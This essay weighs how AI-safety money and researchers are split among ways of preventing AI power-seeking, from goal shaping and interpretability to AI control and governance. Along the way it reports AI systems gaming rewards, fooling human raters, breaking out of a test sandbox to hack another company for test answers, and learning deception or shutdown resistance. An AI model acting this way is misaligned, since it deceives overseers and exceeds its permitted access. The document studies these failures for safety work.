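# How funding and talent are divided among the ways of preventing AI power-seeking, and whether neglect should guide the choice

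## What are the levers against AI power-seeking, and what makes one neglected?

In AI safety, power-seeking means an AI system's efforts to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its goals. It can arise in capable systems that make plans, even if they are neither malicious nor conscious, because power helps with almost any plan. People try to prevent it in different ways. Some train models to have better goals, some study what happens inside models, and some design systems that pursue no goals of their own. Others build safeguards around systems they do not trust, or write the rules for using them. Money and researchers devoted to one kind of work are unavailable for the others, so funders and researchers have to choose. One popular rule of thumb is to choose work that few others have chosen. Whether that rule works here depends partly on what the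 options are and partly on what "neglected" means.

### Why a planning system might seek power

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or political strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough for them to predict what holding power over people would achieve. Such a system might have an objective its designers did not intend. More money and computing power would help it achieve almost any objective, and so would not being switched off. A system that can work this out has a reason to pursue those things, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

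An AI can fail in harmful ways without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when it should serve both A and B. This would become power-seeking if the system hacked into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it from the grid.

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines two ways an AI system could acquire an unintended objective. In specification gaming, a system does what its instructions or scoring literally reward, which is not what anyone wanted. For example, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored the most points. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns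 a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it later. Carlsmith gives the example of a maze-solver that has only seen exits marked with a green arrow, and so learns to look for green arrows. Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming but only sparse, debatable examples of goal misgeneralisation. In 2023 there was no public case of misaligned power-seeking.

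Some evidence of such behaviour has appeared since then. *Loss of control*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes OpenAI models that broke out of a closed test environment without being asked to and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models gained unauthorised access only to complete a narrow task, but this at least slightly resembles the power-seeking people fear. The profile also cites a May 2026 report in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of systems trying to undermine human control or seek long-term power.

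Whether a planner seeks power depends on what it wants, what it can do, and how easy its situation makes it to gain power, and people can act on each of these. Carlsmith addresses the objection that humans plan too, and most of them are not would-be dictators. He replies that most people will not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

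### Three levers

Carlsmith divides the remedies along those lines into three levers. Designers can try to control a system's objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances.

The clearest example of controlling objectives is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training strengthens whatever they rate highly. But the ratings are only a stand-in for what people want. Carlsmith describes an AI system that was trained this way to grasp objects and instead learned to move its hand so that it looked to the human rater as if it were grasping.

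To control capabilities, a developer might build a system that is superb at one kind of scientific research and poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Carlsmith thinks such a system would be comparably useful for curing cancer and much less dangerous. It would have a harder time getting and keeping power.

Circumstances are everything outside the system. Running the system on a computer with no internet connection rules out certain kinds of hacking, whatever its goals. Carlsmith calls this controlling its options, and distinguishes it from controlling its incentives. A system that could lie may choose not to if it is likely to get caught and end up worse off. People often use both methods with each other. For example, a firm pays its contractor, denies the contractor access to the company bank account, and relies on the law to deter other misconduct.

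The levers can partly substitute for one another. If a system's objectives were safe on every physically possible input, nobody would need to restrict its circumstances. The less certain developers are about the objectives, the more they have to rely on restrictions.

In a later essay, Carlsmith divides the levers into two groups, "motivation control" and "option control", and applies them to an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has about an even chance of succeeding, and if she did, she would have to live on the run under another name. Her choice depends on how much she likes her job, how badly she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. The employer can work on several of these at once and need not perfect any of them. Societies likewise make crime difficult and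 teach children that it is wrong. The two-part version shows more clearly than the older three-part one how these approaches combine, but the three-part version is more useful for questions about money and staff, because designing a weaker system and guarding a strong one are different jobs.

### Where the five kinds of work belong

Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, belongs mostly under goals. It includes training on human feedback and methods such as the one Anthropic has used for Claude, in which the model checks its own answers against a written list of principles, revises the answers that break them, and then trains on the revisions. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in what models can do increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. So a company's post-training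 budget pays for both a more capable model and a better-behaved one, and only the second is goal shaping, meaning work that tries to give a model the goals and dispositions its developers intend.

Tool AI means AI designed to answer, predict or do narrow tasks without pursuing goals of its own in the world. It belongs under capabilities, since Carlsmith counts preventing a system from planning as a way of controlling what it can do. But a system that plans, and whose goals extend only ten minutes ahead, can also look rather tool-like, and Carlsmith puts short-sightedness under objectives. Several tools can also combine into a system that is not a tool. For example, one program might predict a company's earnings under a given plan, another generate plans that score well, a third check them for legality, and a fourth split them into tasks. Together they would plan as a chief executive does,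 even though no single program has the goal of running the company.

AI control covers safeguards meant to keep an AI system from causing disaster even if its goals are bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy as two lines of defence. The first trains the model not to pursue bad goals. The second, AI control, assumes that the first may have failed, so it monitors the model and limits its access, as a security team would with an employee it cannot trust. AI control acts on the model's surroundings, so it belongs under circumstances.

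Deployment governance also acts on an AI system's circumstances, through laws, standards, audits and company rules on when and how the system may be used. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. A rule that forbids release until an outside auditor has tested the model affects whether and where the model runs and who oversees it, without changing the model itself. Deployment governance fits this category less neatly than AI control does, because a law could equally require a certain kind of training or limit capabilities, but rules about use are the central case.

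That leaves interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It is not a lever itself, because knowing what a model is aiming at does not by itself change the aim or block the action, but it can improve work on more than one lever. If researchers could read a model's objectives from its internal states, they could check whether goal shaping had succeeded. They could also monitor those states while the model is running and step in when something looks wrong, which is AI control. Shah and colleagues list interpretability among the "enablers" that strengthen their two lines of defence. A monitor that catches bad behaviour could also supply a signal for training, but they caution that the system might then learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. These overlapping uses make it hard to add up effort by lever, since an interpretability researcher's job title does not show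 which lever the work will serve.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Suppose a funder has one more dollar, or a researcher one more year. What matters to either is marginal value, the good that the next unit of effort would do. This can differ a great deal from the good done by all the effort so far, or by the average unit of it. It is also hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three parts that are easier to think about. (How they combine into a formula is a later matter.)

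Importance is how much good would come from solving the problem completely. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort, usually a doubling, would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem now receives, measured as one divided by that effort. Dividing by current effort converts extra money into a percentage increase, so an extra $1 million counts as 10% for a problem that gets $10 million a year and 0.1% for one that gets $1 billion.

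The case for considering neglectedness rests on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of effort achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* compares this to picking fruit, where people take the lowest fruit first and those who come later have to climb.

The most important causes aren't always where an extra dollar does the most good. Childhood immunisation is an example. Few things in global health matter more, and the result would be terrible if everyone stopped paying for vaccines. But governments and large foundations already fund them on a vast scale, which, as 80,000 Hours points out, makes mass immunisation less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor. Someone who ranked causes by importance alone might still give to it, even though the money could do more good against a less serious disease that hardly anyone funds.

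Low effort is not enough either. Ageing is behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes work on its underlying causes. Many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve, which is one reason so few work on it. A problem can therefore score high on neglectedness but low on tractability, and it may be neglected because it is hard to solve.

The scores also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so "malaria" looks more pressing than "global health". Similarly, the lever of AI control looks tiny if it includes only people who use that name for their work, but much larger if it includes everyone who secures the computers that run models.

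### Two meanings of "neglected"

People use "neglected" to mean either that something receives little effort or that it receives less than it should. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the funder where Carlsmith wrote the 2021 report, uses both senses. The neglectedness entry in its *Cause Selection* first states a preference for causes that get less attention from others, then raises the question of whether parts of a cause get little support "relative to their importance". Its *Our Funding Criteria*, which covers biomedical research, uses the relative sense. There, a neglected disease is often one that attracts little money compared with the years of healthy life it destroys.

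Which of two problems is more neglected can depend on whether we measure total effort or effort relative to the problem's burden. Suppose one disease destroys 100 million years of healthy life and gets $10 million for research, while another destroys 1 million years and gets $1 million. The second is ten times as neglected by total funding, but the first is ten times as neglected by funding per year of healthy life lost.

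Neither usage is a mistake, but mixing them causes problems. If "neglected" means "gets less than it should", then the claim that neglected work deserves more effort is true by definition, so there is nothing to investigate. A funder who scores importance and also scores neglectedness relative to importance counts importance twice. Even a low ratio of money to disease burden doesn't show that a disease gets less than it should, because the ratio leaves out tractability. A small budget may be right for a disease that nobody yet knows how to study.

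From here on, "neglected" has only the first meaning. A neglected lever is one that receives little effort, whether or not it should receive more. Two questions remain. The first is factual, and asks how much money and how many researchers now go to each lever. The second is harder. Should the next dollar or researcher go to the lever that receives the least effort, or to the one that matters most in itself, however crowded it is?

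## How large is the AI safety effort, and how far can the counts be trusted?

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, and charitable funders gave the field roughly half a billion dollars that year. They may give about three times as much in 2026. These figures are rough. One person compiled the headcount, mostly from websites, and the funding figure excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Both figures cover AI safety as a whole, so they include some work with little bearing on power-seeking.

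### How many people

The headcount comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that technical research had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one person working full time). Non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, had about 500. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

He began with a list of 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations. For each one he checked the team page, LinkedIn and its publications, then made what he calls an "intuitive guess" of its FTEs. At the big AI companies he tried to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. The curves he fitted to the totals since 2010 give growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and about 30% a year in non-technical ones.

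Those rates don't fit the headline totals very well. Going from 300 people to 600 in three years means growing by 26% a year, and going from 100 to 500 means growing by 71%. The curves cover a longer period, which explains some of the gap, but on the non-technical side a longer list of organisations probably explains more. Of the 489 people in McAleese's non-technical table, 294 work at organisations founded in 2022 or earlier. Many of those organisations have grown since, but it is hard to believe that they had only 100 people between them in 2022. So non-technical work has probably grown a good deal less than fivefold. It has certainly grown, though. McAleese found 45 researchers with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. (Researchers choose their own tags, so some of that rise may be fashion.)

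The estimated growth rate of the technical field is probably too low. McAleese assumes that every organisation has had its present size since it opened, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early counts and so understates growth. One reader who knew the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then worked on existential risk from AI, while McAleese's curve shows about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

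The tables also contain small errors, though these matter much less than the guesswork in each row. The rows for technical organisations add up to 629, but the printed total is 645. Subtracting 25 people at organisations that have since closed from 629 leaves 604, which is the source of the "about 600". The non-technical table lists 45 organisations, while the text gives 49.

McAleese compares the field's size with that of the Human Genome Project (about 3,000 researchers) and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine project (about 2,000). He got both figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

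### Is the headcount too low?

Another reader noticed that McAleese keeps revising his counts for past years upwards. In 2022 he put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but in 2025 he put it above 100. The reader argued that if each update adds people who had already been in the field for years, the latest count is probably missing people too, and the true figure could be 50 to 100% higher. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

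But McAleese had changed his method as well as his list. In the 2022 version he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In the 2025 version he assumed that it had always been its current size, which raises the figure for 2016 even if he found nobody new. The upward revisions are therefore weaker evidence of an undercount than they look, and nobody has worked out how much of the increase comes from the change of method.

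The company figures are a better reason to think the count is low. McAleese estimates 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research's annual survey of who is working on what, lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic. Some of them, such as the trust and safety team and the model welfare team, do work that McAleese may have meant to exclude, but 40 people across 13 teams would still be about three each. For OpenAI, the review lists 17 people under "some names", more than McAleese's 15, though not all of them are full-time safety researchers. McAleese accepted that he could be underestimating the companies because they have grown so fast, and that his method misses staff who work on safety only part of the time,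 of whom there could be many.

Arb Research also estimates how much of each company's staff works on safety. The figure is under 5% at Anthropic, under 3% at Google DeepMind and at OpenAI, under 2% at Meta and under 1% at xAI. AI systems that do safety research do not count as staff. It would be nice to use these shares to check McAleese's numbers, but they are only upper limits, and loose ones. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in November 2026, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Five per cent of that would be 265 people, while McAleese's 40 would be less than 1%. Both are "under 5%". (The two sources are also about a year apart, and Anthropic was growing quickly.)

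The share of a company's staff who work on safety is a poor measure of its safety effort. If a company doubles its sales force and keeps the same number of safety researchers, the share falls. It can also rise without any new safety researchers, if the company cuts other staff. And a small company with a high share may employ fewer safety researchers than a large company with a low one.

### One label for a whole organisation

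How the total divides matters more here than the total itself, and McAleese's method is much worse at estimating the division. He gives each organisation in the technical table one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for AI control, Claude's character and alignment evaluations. All 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, count under "evals". Google DeepMind's 30 are in a miscellaneous category, along with the staff of training programmes such as MATS. That category holds 200 of the table's 629 people, nearly a third.

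Anthropic accounts for about a third of the people in the interpretability category, so moving it to another category would change the split greatly but leave the total the same. Which approach looks neglected therefore depends heavily on where McAleese put a few large employers. Counting by team would avoid this problem, but it would require staff lists from inside the companies.

### How much money

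Most of the charitable money comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (work that brings people and organisations into the field) as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026).

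A grant commitment can cover more than one year's spending. One of the 2026 grants gives Redwood Research, a lab known for its work on AI control, more than $70 million over two years. Another gives Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Much of this money will pay for work in 2027 and later.

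*ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) has figures for eleven funders, of which these are the most important:

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
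| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

All eleven total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The compiler describes many entries as best guesses and warns that some money appears twice, because some funders give to other funders.

The entries vary a lot in quality. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is higher than the $351 million it reports itself, apparently because the compiler included grants from more of its programmes. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and its 2026 figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from the investor Jaan Tallinn, is the midpoint of the $20 million to $40 million it plans to give in 2026. Its 2025 figure covers all 89 of its grants, including a few for biosecurity and other causes. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric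 and Wendy Schmidt, made 27 grants in 2025, mainly to academics.

The OpenAI Foundation's entry is the least reliable. The foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held a stake in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, and its giving then sped up. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

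It is unclear how much of this is for AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba announced more than $130 million in grants from the foundation's AI resilience programme. The programme has four parts: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Zaremba doesn't say how much each part receives. *ai safety funder bulletin* appears to have counted the whole sum as AI safety in its estimate of $250 million for 2026. Only the work on model safety clearly bears on power-seeking, so the relevant figure could be far smaller.

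The list of eleven funders leaves out two large sources of money, government and the AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute isn't on the list, yet it is the biggest employer in McAleese's count, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its research budget therefore isn't counted as philanthropy, and neither are the safety budgets of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

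### Has Anthropic's stock market listing changed the total?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half the company's staff have joined a programme for donating their shares. The company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, enough to draw roughly another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share.

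Very little of that money can move in 2026. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants to charities. These have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay there for years. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. But the company describes those pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money or when.

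The pledges also don't reserve anything for AI safety. The charities Pollard found preparing for the windfall include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. But if employees gave even 1% of the $23 billion to AI safety in a single year, that would be $230 million, or about two thirds of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

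Established funders have changed how they plan. Coefficient Giving cites the possible wave of new money as one reason to spend more now, since organisations need time to hire before they can use larger sums well. Berger expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, which neither had done when Stan (2026) reported this in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Stan also pointed out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. That money could shrink quickly if AI share prices fell.

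### What the Shallow Review covers

People who want to know what this money and staff produce often start with the Shallow Review. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and its reviewers admit that they are "not specialists in almost any of it". According to the review's *Methodology* page, they collected more than 3,000 links from preprint servers, forums, newsletters and elsewhere, covering the year to the end of November 2025. They used language models to filter the links, found that the models missed things, and then went through the filtered links by hand. They sorted the work into about 70 research agendas and asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew.

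The 2025 review has about 800 links, up from 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers say they "looked harder and the field has grown", but they put the field's growth at around 20% a year, so most of the latest increase must come from looking harder.

The reviewers also exclude policy, standards, legislation and highly secure data centres, as well as most work on restraining what AI systems can do. So they cover research on models' goals far more fully than deployment governance or efforts to limit capabilities. A reader looking for gaps might mistake these exclusions for evidence that hardly anyone works on those levers. The reviewers also found mostly "legible" work, the kind that becomes a paper or a blog post, and they used no private information.

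Adding up the entries doesn't work either, because the same person or paper can appear under several agendas. For example, a paper on making models less prone to flattery and jailbreaks appears under both Google DeepMind and post-training. Many of the staffing estimates are also very wide, such as 10 to 50 FTEs for making models forget dangerous knowledge. For the post-training teams at AI companies, the reviewers suggest more than 500 "in some sense", which is close to McAleese's total for the whole technical field. Including or excluding those people changes the estimated size of AI safety more than any of the errors described so far.

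### Dollars, heads and papers

Suppose we had perfect counts. We could still rank fields differently depending on what we counted.

McAleese counts twice as many technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind as at OpenAI (30 against 15), but Arb Research lists nearly the same number of recent outputs for each (14 and 13). Anthropic is ahead of both companies on each measure, with 40 researchers and 21 outputs. Output counts are hard to compare partly because outputs take such different amounts of work. OpenAI puts much of its public safety work into system cards, reports of around 60 pages that accompany its new models. A system card may take many people months to produce, while a blog post may take one person a week.

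Publications are an even worse guide to how a company divides its staff between safety and everything else. AI companies rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but they publish a fair amount of their safety research, so safety's share of publications is larger than its share of staff. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which lowers safety's share of its publications. Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate site, so anyone who counts only the posts on its main research page will miss them.

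Headcount and funding can give different pictures of the field's size because some researchers cost much more than others. Redwood Research and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each had ten people in McAleese's count. But Redwood now has more than $70 million to spend over two years, and a university group of that size is unlikely to have anything close. Coefficient Giving's larger grants often pay for computing power and for salaries that can compete with those at AI companies, which a headcount doesn't measure.

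The counts also cover different periods. A grant funds work over the next few years, a headcount describes the present, and a paper reports work finished some time ago. A new field that has just attracted a lot of money can therefore have few staff and almost no papers.

Suppose one field has 20 people who run expensive experiments on a yearly budget of $40 million and publish 10 papers. A second field has 60 people, most of them doctoral students, who work on $8 million and publish 50 papers. The first field is three times as neglected as the second if we count people, and five times as neglected if we count papers. But the second is five times as neglected as the first if we count dollars.

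It makes sense for donors to count dollars and for researchers to count people. An extra $1 million would raise the first field's budget by 2.5% and the second's by 12.5%. One extra researcher would enlarge the first field by 5% and the second by less than 2%. So a donor and a researcher could reasonably disagree about which field is neglected. But extra money helps only if the field is short of money. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI safety currently has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, counting dollars will make the field look better supplied than it is.

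## How much effort goes into shaping models' goals and studying their internals?

The number of people working on goal shaping depends on what we count. It is more than 500 if we include everyone in the AI companies' post-training teams, but may be a few dozen if we include only those looking for ways to align AI far more capable than humans. Interpretability has about 120 researchers by one count and several hundred by another.

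### What post-training teams do

A language model that has only learned to predict text is an awkward product. It may answer a customer's question with more questions, because a lot of text looks like that. Post-training teams turn it into an assistant, usually by training on human feedback. People can't rate every answer, so the team trains a second model to predict their ratings, then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

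Companies use written principles, which they call specifications or constitutions, to train models, as Anthropic has done with Claude. Arb Research points out that a company can also measure how far a model departs from these principles. Without a written standard, it is hard to say whether a strange answer is a fault. Character training goes beyond rules and tries to give the model lasting traits, such as honesty and empathy, while keeping out others, such as flattery.

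Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it deceptive or resistant to shutdown in unrelated situations. One counterintuitive remedy, inoculation prompting, is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. Researchers hope that a model that cheats on a coding test because it was told to will be less likely to cheat in general.

Companies would pay for most of this even if nobody worried about power-seeking. Customers want a model that follows instructions, tells the truth and isn't rude, and post-training helps with all three. But companies have less commercial reason to fix faults that customers never see. A model that behaved well in every ordinary conversation but would grab power given a good chance might sell just as well as one that wouldn't.

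### More than 500 people "in some sense"

Arb Research doesn't break down its figure of more than 500 people by company or task. Post-training also makes models more capable, so only some of these people are shaping goals. If a fifth of them were, that would be about 100 people.

Publication counts don't help much in estimating effort. The reviewers list 16 outputs on alignment during post-training, 13 on character training and 11 on specifications and constitutions, compared with 44 from one branch of interpretability that has 50 to 100 people. The post-training count is probably low because most of the teams' findings stay inside the companies.

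These people may or may not be solving the right problem. Arb Research lists assumptions behind the hope that this kind of training will be enough, including that AI will improve fairly smoothly, that a model would find it hard to deceive people at its first attempt, and that training a model towards what we want also steers it away from what we don't want. Good behaviour in today's models is only weak evidence for these assumptions. Evan Hubinger, who leads a stress-testing team at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but still considers alignment unsolved (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

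### The June 2026 dispute

In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published a short post, *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*. They had talked to someone who assumed that a large share of the AI safety community was working out how to align superintelligent AI, and they wanted to correct this. (The original title said that almost nobody was working on alignment at all. They later called it "unnecessarily provocative".)

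They could name only a few groups. These included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing a theoretical idea of Paul Christiano's, and "probably" Sequent, which had been public for a day. They also named parts of Google DeepMind that work on the theory of agents and on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The rest were scattered people at universities or working alone, and the list ended in question marks. They wrote that most other people in AI safety do work that helps less directly, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, AI control and policy. They did not call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

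Christiano replied that there were probably "a few hundred people" doing what he would call direct alignment work. He included research on supervising models at tasks that people struggle to check, on how training carries over to new situations, on interpretability, and on provoking models into bad behaviour to study it. Much of this work uses existing models, but he expects many of the lessons to remain important for stronger ones. His own project was at the top of the short list, so he had no obvious stake in the wider definition. He agreed with part of the complaint, saying that far more effort has gone into gradual improvements than into methods that would work at any level of capability. He thinks machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists underrate such methods.

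The main disagreement is over how much we can learn from weak systems about strong ones. A defender of the short list argued that people who set out to align a current model will drift towards methods that work now, often only because the model is weak. Another commenter thought trial and error was no use, because we would have to build a superintelligent system to test anything on it, and the first serious error could kill us.

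Researchers may not have to align every future system at once. One commenter distinguished methods that work at any level of capability from methods that work on the earliest superintelligent systems. The second kind might be much easier to find, and it might be enough if those early systems had time to work out how to align their successors. In that case, work on current models looks far more relevant, because the earliest superintelligent systems may not differ much from the models just before them.

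I find the short list hard to defend even on its own terms.

Another commenter pointed out that debate will not work indefinitely either and only produces rewards for training, so it is odd to include it but leave out other work on training current models. Readers also suggested missing groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which still has a very small alignment team, and teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Even ARC is a slightly strange case. On one commenter's reading, its methods should produce models that follow their specification, whatever their underlying goals. A model with the goal of turning the world into paperclips would pass if it never acted on that goal.

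### Three sizes for one lever

The dispute leaves at least three ways to measure the effort on goal shaping:

| What counts | Who that includes | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| All post-training | The AI companies' post-training teams | More than 500 |
| Research on making AI systems aligned, including today's | Christiano's "direct alignment work" | A few hundred |
| Only work aimed directly at superintelligent AI | ARC, Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered researchers | Perhaps a few dozen |

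Christiano gave no breakdown, but his number is plausible. Five of Arb Research's agendas outside interpretability clearly concern models' goals or the training that produces them: synthetic training data (50 to 150 FTEs), the quality of human feedback data (20 to 50), safer reinforcement learning (20 to 70), the values models already have (30), and the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training (10 to 50). Together they total 130 to 350 FTEs, with some double counting.

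The last row of the table is closer to a guess. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists four FTEs at ARC and eight in total at the three active groups that study the theory of agents. A full count would add Sequent, the DeepMind researchers and the independents to those twelve.

Suppose there are 500 researchers under the widest definition, 300 under the middle one and 30 under the narrowest. One more researcher then adds 0.2% to the effort under the widest definition and more than 3% under the narrowest, so the work is about 17 times as neglected under the narrowest definition. But the narrowest definition is accurate only if the other 470 people contribute nothing to aligning superintelligent AI. If their work is even a tenth as useful for that purpose, they add the equivalent of 47 more people, for an effective total of 77, which is still small but more than double the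 original 30.

### Counting interpretability researchers

McAleese's table has ten organisations in the interpretability category, with 122 FTEs between them. Anthropic has 40 of these, Goodfire (founded in 2024) has 29, Transluce has 15, David Bau's university group has 12, and the other six have 26 in total. Because each organisation has only one label, the 122 includes all of Anthropic's safety researchers and none of Google DeepMind's. It also leaves out most academics.

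Arb Research splits the field into 14 agendas:

| Agenda | Aim | FTEs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Break internal states into separate concepts | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts | Watch internal states for signs of, say, deception | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering | Change behaviour by altering internal states | 20–100 | 15 |
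| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to training examples | 30–60 | 12 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Use simple tools on specific safety problems | 30–60 | 3 |
| Other interpretability | Various | 30–60 | 19 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Tell when a model is lying | 10–50 | 11 |
| Learning dynamics | Follow how structures form during training | 10–50 | 14 |
| Representation geometry | Find simple patterns in internal states | 10–50 | 13 |
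| Extracting latent knowledge | Recover what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 | 9 |
| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 | 9 |
| Causal abstractions | Test whether a model implements a given algorithm | 10–30 | 3 |
| Human inductive biases | Relate how models learn to how people learn | 4 | 6 |

The columns total 384 to 934 FTEs and 202 outputs, but even 384 could be too high. The entries for pragmatic and "other" interpretability list the same ten people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom studies model internals full time. A reasonable guess for the whole field is two or three hundred people, given what each source leaves out or counts twice.

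Output counts are an even worse measure of effort. Sparse coding has almost 15 times as many outputs as pragmatic interpretability, but less than twice as many people if we take the middle of each range. One of the three outputs in the Shallow Review's entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) is a study with 35 authors, in which researchers tried to find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model.

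### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

Sparse coding had the most outputs of any interpretability agenda in 2025, and its main tool is the sparse autoencoder. When a model reads a piece of text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Any one of these numbers tends to respond to many unrelated things, which makes the list hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list, *x*, as a sum of items from a large dictionary:

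*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the given text. Training pushes the sum to match *x* closely while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero. Researchers hoped each pattern would correspond to one concept, so they could identify what the model was representing.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether this helped with the practical task of detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). They compared it with a linear probe, which is about the simplest kind of classifier. From labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, the probe learns one set of weights for the activations, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful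 requests and low for harmless ones.

The team thought that sparse autoencoders might do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that used only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data. To test this, they trained classifiers on 4,046 examples, using Google's open Gemma 2 model, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous question but asked only for synonyms of its key words.

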